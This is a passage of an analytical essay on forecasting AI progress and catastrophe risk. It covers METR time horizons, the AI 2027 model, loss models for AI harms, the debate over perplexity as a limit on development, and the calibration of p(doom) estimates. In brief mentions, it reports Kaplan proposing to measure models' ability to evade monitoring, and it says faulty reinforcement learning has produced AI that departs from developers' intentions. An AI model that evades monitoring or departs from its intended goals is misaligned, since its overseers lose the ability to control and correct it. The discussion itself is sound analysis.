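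They also disclosed a bug in the code for estimating how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 times at the halfway point instead of 1.87. The error moved the model's median by about nine months, and none of the published intervals allowed for it.

The team released a new model the same month. AI Futures (2025), which introduced it, described earlier attempts, including a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need and arrived at a median of 2050. Cotra was forecasting a broader milestone, before the recent advances, but a two-decade gap between reasonable methods is still a sign of large structural uncertainty.

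### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has an AI attempt each one. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR ran each AI about eight times per task and fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In a simple form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the AI succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

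METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long tasks take a human expert. People easily misread it as the time an AI can work on its own, but an AI may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert 12 hours. An AI also fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon. The horizon describes performance on METR's own tasks, which until recently were nearly all software tasks.

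The intervals have become very wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few very long tasks, METR often had to guess how long people would need for them, and the best models were close to completing every task.

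Leaving out the interval hides much of the uncertainty in an extrapolation. If horizons double every four months from a starting point of 12 hours, AI would manage a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours, in 15 months. The upper end of the interval gives five months and the lower end gives 20. Lifland and Jurkovic entered their 15-minute starting horizon as a single figure, although the assumed shape of growth affected their results far more.

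The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. This widened the intervals by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because an error that doubles every horizon raises the whole line on the chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

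Even when the slope is steady, some doublings can be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 15-minute horizon in the AI 2027 model falls within this easier range, so part of the fast growth that Lifland and Jurkovic saw as a sign of acceleration may have come from AIs crossing it.

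METR published the current version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon can't show this difference, so a reader who extends the line to "AI researchers by next year" is assuming that judgement will improve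 as fast as coding.

### The forecast and events up to late 2026

In AI 2027, a superhuman coder arrives in early 2027, so the scenario's central prediction is still open. A mid-2026 update estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. This was a self-assessment, but METR's findings also fit rapid progress. According to Newsroom America, a November 2026 METR study concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

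The technology writer Ramez Naam judged the forecasts much less favourably in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), comparing them with OpenAI and Google data on the work their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons implied by AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as those the companies observed. Horizons that others had extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

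Both assessments could be right. The authors judged the overall pace of events, while Naam looked at the length of real tasks that AI completes. Everyday work is messier than a test with clear instructions and automatic scoring. His ratios are strong evidence that benchmark horizons don't describe office work, but weaker evidence about when AI will automate research, because a company can reorganise work into pieces that suit its AI. A superhuman coder in 2027 would not show that the timelines model was sound, because its forecast could come true even if the reasons behind it were poor.

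### Multiplying frequencies and losses

Governments and insurers also want figures for particular harms. To estimate what AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost in a year, a modeller can ask security experts about each step and multiply their answers. In an invented example, 1,000 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, so the expected loss is $100 million.

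If the experts' 90% interval for each of the four factors runs from one third to three times the central estimate, the width of the interval for the product depends on whether the errors in the four estimates are related.

| Errors in the four factors | 90% interval for the loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $11 million to $900 million | $240 million |
| All in the same direction | $1.2 million to $8.1 billion | $3.5 billion |

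These calculations assume that each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The central estimate is $100 million in both rows, but the averages differ by a factor of 15. The errors may well be related, as with the steps in Carlsmith's argument, since an expert who overrates criminals' skill may overrate both how often they attack and how often they succeed. A modeller who reports only "$100 million" omits the part of the result that matters most to an insurer.

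Comparisons of risk can be more reliable than estimates of total risk. If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 7.5% and changes nothing else, losses go up by half, whatever the other three figures are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly let its staff use the Reactor Safety Study to compare designs after rejecting the study's estimate of overall risk.

Such a model also works only for harms that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, begin with a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period is

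*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N.

*N* is the random number of events and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. To use this model, an analyst has to know roughly what an event would look like. If a new drug may damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage is and need only its probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that people haven't yet imagined many of the possible catastrophes from advanced AI, and that analysts tend to infer future risks from past ones.

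### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have never happened, while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the cycle would repeat with new scenarios.

They take terrorism insurance as a precedent. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, under specified wind conditions. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area. The precedent is only partial, because insurers were asked to estimate the size of the loss and not its probability, and for AI the probability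 is harder to estimate.

An example shows what the proposal could add. Suppose there are three kinds of AI disaster, each with a 1% chance per year and a cost of $10 billion. One has already happened, someone has imagined another, and nobody has thought of the third. An analyst who relies on history expects losses of $100 million a year. Adding the imagined disaster raises the estimate to $200 million, but the true figure is $300 million. Speculation therefore improves the estimate, but even perfect underwriters would underestimate the losses.

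The separation matters because Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" scenarios, with many causes and possible countermeasures. Detail helps an underwriter estimate the damage, but it can also make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail lowers its probability. If a scenario depends on ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all ten is about 11%. Someone who has spent weeks making the story convincing is less likely to notice this.

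AI 2027 offers a rough comparison between forecasts by people who wrote the scenario and forecasts by people who did not. Both the latest median (2033, from FutureSearch's forecasters) and the earliest (2028, from Jurkovic) came from people who had not written it. Independence may remove one source of bias, but it doesn't supply the missing data. Underwriters who have never seen a claim for an AI catastrophe have no record to show whether their probabilities are calibrated.

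### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested using one number to help decide how far AI development should go. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own scores. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words or word fragments that actually come next in a text, then

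perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. Developers track the logarithm of perplexity, called the "pretraining loss", during the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They recommended perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

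Developers can calculate perplexity to several decimal places, but it doesn't measure danger precisely, and it isn't easy to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into fragments. For example, two models might give a passage the same overall probability, about one in 26 billion. If one divides it into 12 fragments and the other into nine, their perplexities are 7.4 and 14.4, even though they predict the passage equally well.

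Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models improve at tasks such as coding by trial and feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capabilities at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o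 and o3. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which also supports the point.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily cheat by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without changing its abilities. A limit on the first stage would also encourage them to focus more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

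Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in how any limit works, but these objections don't depend on trusting Anthropic. The reversed order of GPT-4.5 and o3 is enough to show that loss alone can rank models wrongly. Perplexity does have an advantage over computing power, a common basis for AI rules. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz points out that much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently, and a limit on computing power would miss those gains.

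Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Using four measures would be harder to game but also harder to enforce, for the same reason that Congress wants a single score for each bill. If a new model stayed within the limit on loss but was good at evading monitoring, regulators would need to have agreed in advance which measure decides.

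## Whether AI risk estimates can be calibrated

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, as they can with a forecast of an AI's test score. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such forecasts. They don't object to researchers or companies making them. But a government has to justify its actions to the people it restricts, such as developers who want to release their models openly, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability alone can't do that.

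Their argument runs as follows:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts.
2. Nothing similar to AI extinction has ever happened.
3. Nobody has a reliable theory from which to calculate its probability.
4. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting it, and ordinary scoring can't reveal who exaggerates rare risks.
5. Governments should therefore choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

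### Similar events and reliable theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For the risk that AI causes human extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

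Defenders of forecasting often argue that all events are unique in some way (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). No country had left the euro when forecasters considered whether Greece would, but they could treat it as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extinction caused by AI differs from such cases only in degree, so the dispute is about how much difference is too much. Governments also plan for nuclear war, although countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. An estimate based on few precedents can still be useful, but sensible people can draw very different numbers from the same history.

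A good theory can compensate for a lack of historical cases. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can also calculate how large an impact would darken the sky enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

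Experts' theories about AI contradict each other. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly agreed about current facts and disagreed about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI as spam filters block junk mail, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the finding helps explain why more facts about today's AI have not settled the argument.

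### Personal judgement

Without history or theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where the estimates of a fairly pessimistic AI expert and a fairly optimistic superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. The participants' written reasons don't help a reader choose between these estimates. Some speculated that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, while others speculated that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

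Defenders of p(doom) reply that people make claims about the future anyway, and numbers make these claims easier to compare. One reader might take Narayanan and Kapoor's own word, "negligible", to mean one in 1,000 and another, one in a billion.

Numerical estimates, unlike statements such as "I'm worried" or "I'm not very worried", can also show what evidence would change someone's mind. Suppose Anna puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and Ben puts it at 20%. They also estimate the chance that AI will black out a major city within three years, Anna at 5% and Ben at 60%. If the blackout happens, Anna's estimate can rise to at most 20% (1% divided by 5%) and Ben's to at most 33% (20% divided by 60%), so the blackout could nearly end their disagreement. If it doesn't happen, Ben loses a little credibility.

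Such tests have settled little so far. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a follow-up study to the tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

Even a very rough number can distinguish one position from another. Someone who puts the risk at 50% will probably want different policies from someone who puts it at 0.1%, even if the difference between 30% and 70% hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that listeners understand the numbers well enough for this. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimistic. But their comment also shows how a number can be useful, because it puts their own threshold at about 0.015%, which they could hardly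 have conveyed in words.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is almost no evidence of whether she exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always states the true probability, and the second does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score, we would need about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between probability and outcome.

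The numbers are so large because the two are forecasting different events, and luck then outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a one in a million chance. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none, so this result would be strong evidence that the estimates were too high.

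Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic exaggeration of rare risks undetectable. Their conclusion about AI mostly holds, because nobody has 300 independent events that resemble AI extinction, and someone who is good at forecasting dam failures may be bad at forecasting AI. Philip Tetlock, who helped organise the tournament, had accepted much of this beforehand. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

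Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters an incentive to guess high, because anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster will choose a number towards the top of her range.

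For example, a forecaster might consider it equally likely that the risk is one in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by stating the average, 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. She should also use the average when betting or making a decision, so stating it isn't an exaggeration, although it looks like one. The argument about who takes up forecasting is stronger, but we can't use it to estimate how large the bias is.

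### Unknown does not mean low

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible" and to reject restrictions on AI development. A commenter on their essay objected that when nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also make sure their policies help if it turns out to be high. The commenter added that Narayanan and Kapoor can't confidently claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, since that claim also requires knowledge they say nobody has.

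The choice of test matters because the range of estimates is so wide. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A cybersecurity programme that costs $1 billion and prevents $2 billion of ordinary crime passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test even if AI can never cause a catastrophe. A rule that slows AI development at a cost of $100 billion, and whose only benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, fails the test whatever the risk is. Yet if the rule removed a fifth of a 1% chance of a $100 trillion disaster, it would be worth $200 billion, while at a 0.01% chance it would be worth only $2 billion. A government that applies the test in effect acts as if the risk were low.

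Narayanan and Kapoor's essay examines reasons the estimates might be too high and sets aside reasons they might be too low. They defend this choice on political grounds, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for a liberal government, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. It also gives less guidance when inaction could harm people who never agreed to the danger.

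Their later work puts more weight on preparing for serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected treating it like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it could improve itself. They favour a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is useful at almost any level of AI risk, so resilience partly answers the reader's objection. It may not be enough if the risk is high.

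### The record on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave in 2022 to four AI results achieved by July 2025.

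| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' probabilities imply that the chance of all four results happening was about one in 32,000 if the results were independent, and could be as high as 2.3% if they always occurred together. Because all four depend on the general pace of AI progress, they are closer to one forecasting error than to four separate ones.

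The forecasters were too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

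AI forecasts from the past two years show a similar pattern. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Subject | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
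| METR time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

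Todd's own forecasts for the two test scores were higher than most, so the typical forecaster was even further off. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months.

One mistake could explain many of these errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts on several subjects were all too low.

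Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. The same survey was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed AI researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones from an earlier survey and judged them "just right" overall, but that was in 2023, before the surprises in mathematics. The blog Planned Obsolescence says that language models had already surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Forecasters have not always underestimated AI's abilities, but their large errors have mostly been underestimates.

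### From AI progress to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that participants who gave higher probabilities to AI progress are also more likely to be right about extinction.

Part of the reason may be that catastrophe depends on much more than progress. In a simple form,

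risk = chance that people build very powerful AI × chance that it then causes extinction.

If the superforecasters had put the first factor at 50%, becoming certain of it and changing nothing else would only double their median risk for 2100, from 0.38% to 0.76%, which is still well below the AI experts' median of 3%. Underestimated progress could explain the whole gap only if they had put the first factor at about 13% or less. Faster progress might also raise the second factor by leaving less time for safety research, but we can't tell by how much from a record of predicting test scores.

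Even over 18 months, predicting AI's abilities was a different skill from predicting their effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. The same people could still have greatly underestimated its abilities in mathematics.

Milestones can also be much narrower than they sound. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition made it almost irrelevant to policy.

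More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Some concern AI's effects on work and the economy, which are closer to the dangers people worry about. The answers may show whether forecasting skill over five to eight years is associated with any particular view of extinction, but seventy years of the extinction forecasts will still be untested.

### The case for exact numbers

The best evidence for stating exact probabilities comes from foreign policy. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, US military chiefs privately gave Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good.

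In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much such vagueness reduces accuracy. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in the Good Judgment Project, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had given a word instead of a number, then recalculated the Brier scores. With three categories ("low", "moderate" and "high"), 95% becomes 83.3%. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

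| Number of categories | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Three | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 15% | 562% |

With three categories, the superforecasters' median loss was 55%. Their percentage losses were large partly because their original scores were often close to zero, so a small increase was a large percentage change. Still, rounding harmed the best forecasts most. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, accepts that concerns about false precision "can be real" but says that vague categories discard information from the most accurate forecasters.

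Even among superforecasters, the average forecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 categories of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This was a cautious estimate, but it supports saying "30%" instead of "a fair chance" much more than saying "4.75%" instead of "5%".

Results for small probabilities were mixed. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 15% to the midpoint of the lowest of seven categories, superforecasters' scores became 32% worse at the median. For all forecasters, the median score improved slightly, but the average got worse. The tournament's median estimates of AI extinction all fall in this lowest category. Rounding would change them all to about 7% and hide an important disagreement, whether or not any of the original numbers was accurate.

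The study by Friedman and colleagues is a good reason to give an exact probability that AI will pass a certain test by next summer, but it leaves open how exact anyone should be about extinction by 2100. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and the project asked only questions that would have an answer before it ended. The researchers say that their data don't support conclusions about forecasts over several years. Nobody can calculate whether rounding made a forecast better or worse until the outcome is known.

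### The comparison with pandemic and climate models

Like long-range climate projections, estimates of AI risk get slow feedback. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without extinction would be only 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate (99% against 90%), so that outcome would be weak evidence of who was right.

People can also drop the conditions from AI estimates when they repeat them, as they did with IHME's projection and RCP8.5. Marcus Williams's estimate of a 70% chance of extinction assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, but it looks like an unconditional forecast when people quote it without that assumption.

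Critics reran the model behind the climate damage study, but most p(doom) figures have no published model to rerun. The AI 2027 timelines forecast has one, but that model predicts AI's abilities, not extinction.

Even a future without safety measures is harder to define for AI than for climate change. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate researchers can describe a world in which nobody tries to limit emissions. But AI companies have to make their systems controllable and reliable to sell them, so there is no obvious line between ordinary product development and risk reduction.

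The lack of outcomes is a bigger obstacle. IHME forecast daily, so there were soon enough outcomes to show that its intervals were too narrow. A p(doom) concerns one event, and if that event is extinction, nobody will be left to score the estimate. Neither the person who gives a p(doom) of 10% nor their critics can therefore show whether it is calibrated.

The known errors also differ in direction. People who treated RCP8.5 as the expected future overestimated emissions, while forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. Anyone who learned from RCP8.5 to discount dramatic projections would have predicted AI poorly since 2022. Raising every p(doom) by a few points would be just as unjustified, because nobody has measured the error in estimates of how likely powerful AI is to lead to catastrophe.

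## Ways to present AI risk estimates

Nobody can yet show that an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is calibrated, but people who publish one can make it harder to misread. They can give a range, state how good the evidence is, name their assumptions, show how far experts disagree, or add forecasts that can soon be checked. They can also explain how a catastrophe could happen without giving a probability.

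The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written for governments with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It quotes probabilities for some near-term advances in AI, describes four scenarios for 2030 without probabilities, and gives no figure for the risk that people lose control of AI.

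### A range with a reason for its width

A range corrects false precision and, if it is wide enough, overprecision. In most experiments it reduces trust only slightly, and readers notice how wide it is. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Some saw the words "very likely" beside the IPCC's official range of above 90%. Others saw a range only five percentage points wide. When asked what range the authors had in mind, the first group gave one about 23 points wide and the second gave one about 11 points wide.

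A range around a probability needs more explanation than a range around a death toll. If a forecaster expects 3,000 to 30,000 deaths, the actual toll will fall inside or outside her range. If she gives extinction a probability of 2% to 20%, humanity will either die out or survive, and neither outcome can show that the range was too narrow. She also has to explain what the width means, because her estimate may vary from day to day, or she may get 2% under one reasonable assumption and 20% under another. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) likewise tells IPCC authors to explain what determines the ends of a range and to estimate the role of structural uncertainty, which experts tend to underestimate.

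Some philosophers and economists treat such a range as a set of probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gets 2% if she assumes developers will notice dangerous behaviour in tests, and 20% if she assumes they won't. If she has no basis for weighing the two assumptions, she can keep both probabilities instead of averaging them. This is honest, but she can no longer calculate a single expected loss, so she needs another rule for making decisions.

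In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill examine a rule in which the stakes determine how much confidence a decision requires. A forecaster might have medium confidence in a range of 2% to 20% but high confidence only in one of 0.1% to 50%. An official would use the narrower range for a cheap, easily reversed precaution and the wider one for a decision with much more at stake.

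### When a range is enough to decide

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and the catastrophe would cost 1,000. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and the precaution removes a fraction *r* of the risk, the expected saving is 1,000*rp*. The precaution is worth its cost when

*p* > 1/(1,000*r*).

The table applies this to a range of 2% to 20%.

| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Worth it if *p* exceeds | Expected saving if *p* is 2% | Expected saving if *p* is 20% |
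|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.2 | 2 |

If the precaution removes a tenth of the risk, the whole range lies above the threshold, so two officials who put the risk at 2% and 20% should both pay for it and don't need to settle their argument. If it removes only a hundredth, the threshold falls inside the range, so the official who believes 20% should pay for it and the one who believes 2% should not.

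The range also shows when research would be useful. Suppose 2% and 20% are equally likely to be right. An official who buys the weaker precaution loses 0.8 units in the first case and gains 1 in the second, an average gain of 0.1. If she could first find out which probability was right, she would buy it only at 20%, and her average gain would be 0.5. Research that might tell her is worth up to 0.4 units. It is worth nothing for the stronger precaution, because she would buy that at either probability.

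In both rows, the precaution is worth taking if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way in his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average. His calculation works whether the risk is 5% or 30%, but it requires an estimate of how much the mathematicians' work would help. Public argument concentrates on *p*, although *r* matters just as much and may be even less certain.

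### Likelihood and confidence as separate scales

A probability of 10% can come from thousands of observations or from a hunch. The IPCC distinguishes these cases by using two scales. One describes how likely an outcome is:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
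| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale describes how much the authors trust a finding, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. They base this on the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and on the agreement between experts, which they rate as low, medium or high. For example, they could have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to say "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

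Stating confidence separately addresses the main problem with published p(doom) figures, which is that readers mistake personal judgements for measurements. But the IPCC's rules would exclude most of these figures altogether. Authors may give an event a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that instead. When a process is poorly known or can't be measured, they should not state a level of confidence either. Human extinction from AI seems to fit both descriptions, so an IPCC for AI that followed these rules would probably not publish an estimate of its likelihood.

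The IPCC's words are also poorly suited to catastrophes. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 9% would have to call it "very unlikely", which sounds like a reason to stop worrying. That term covers everything from 0 to 10%, so an official couldn't tell from it whether the risk exceeds the 1% at which the stronger precaution becomes worthwhile.

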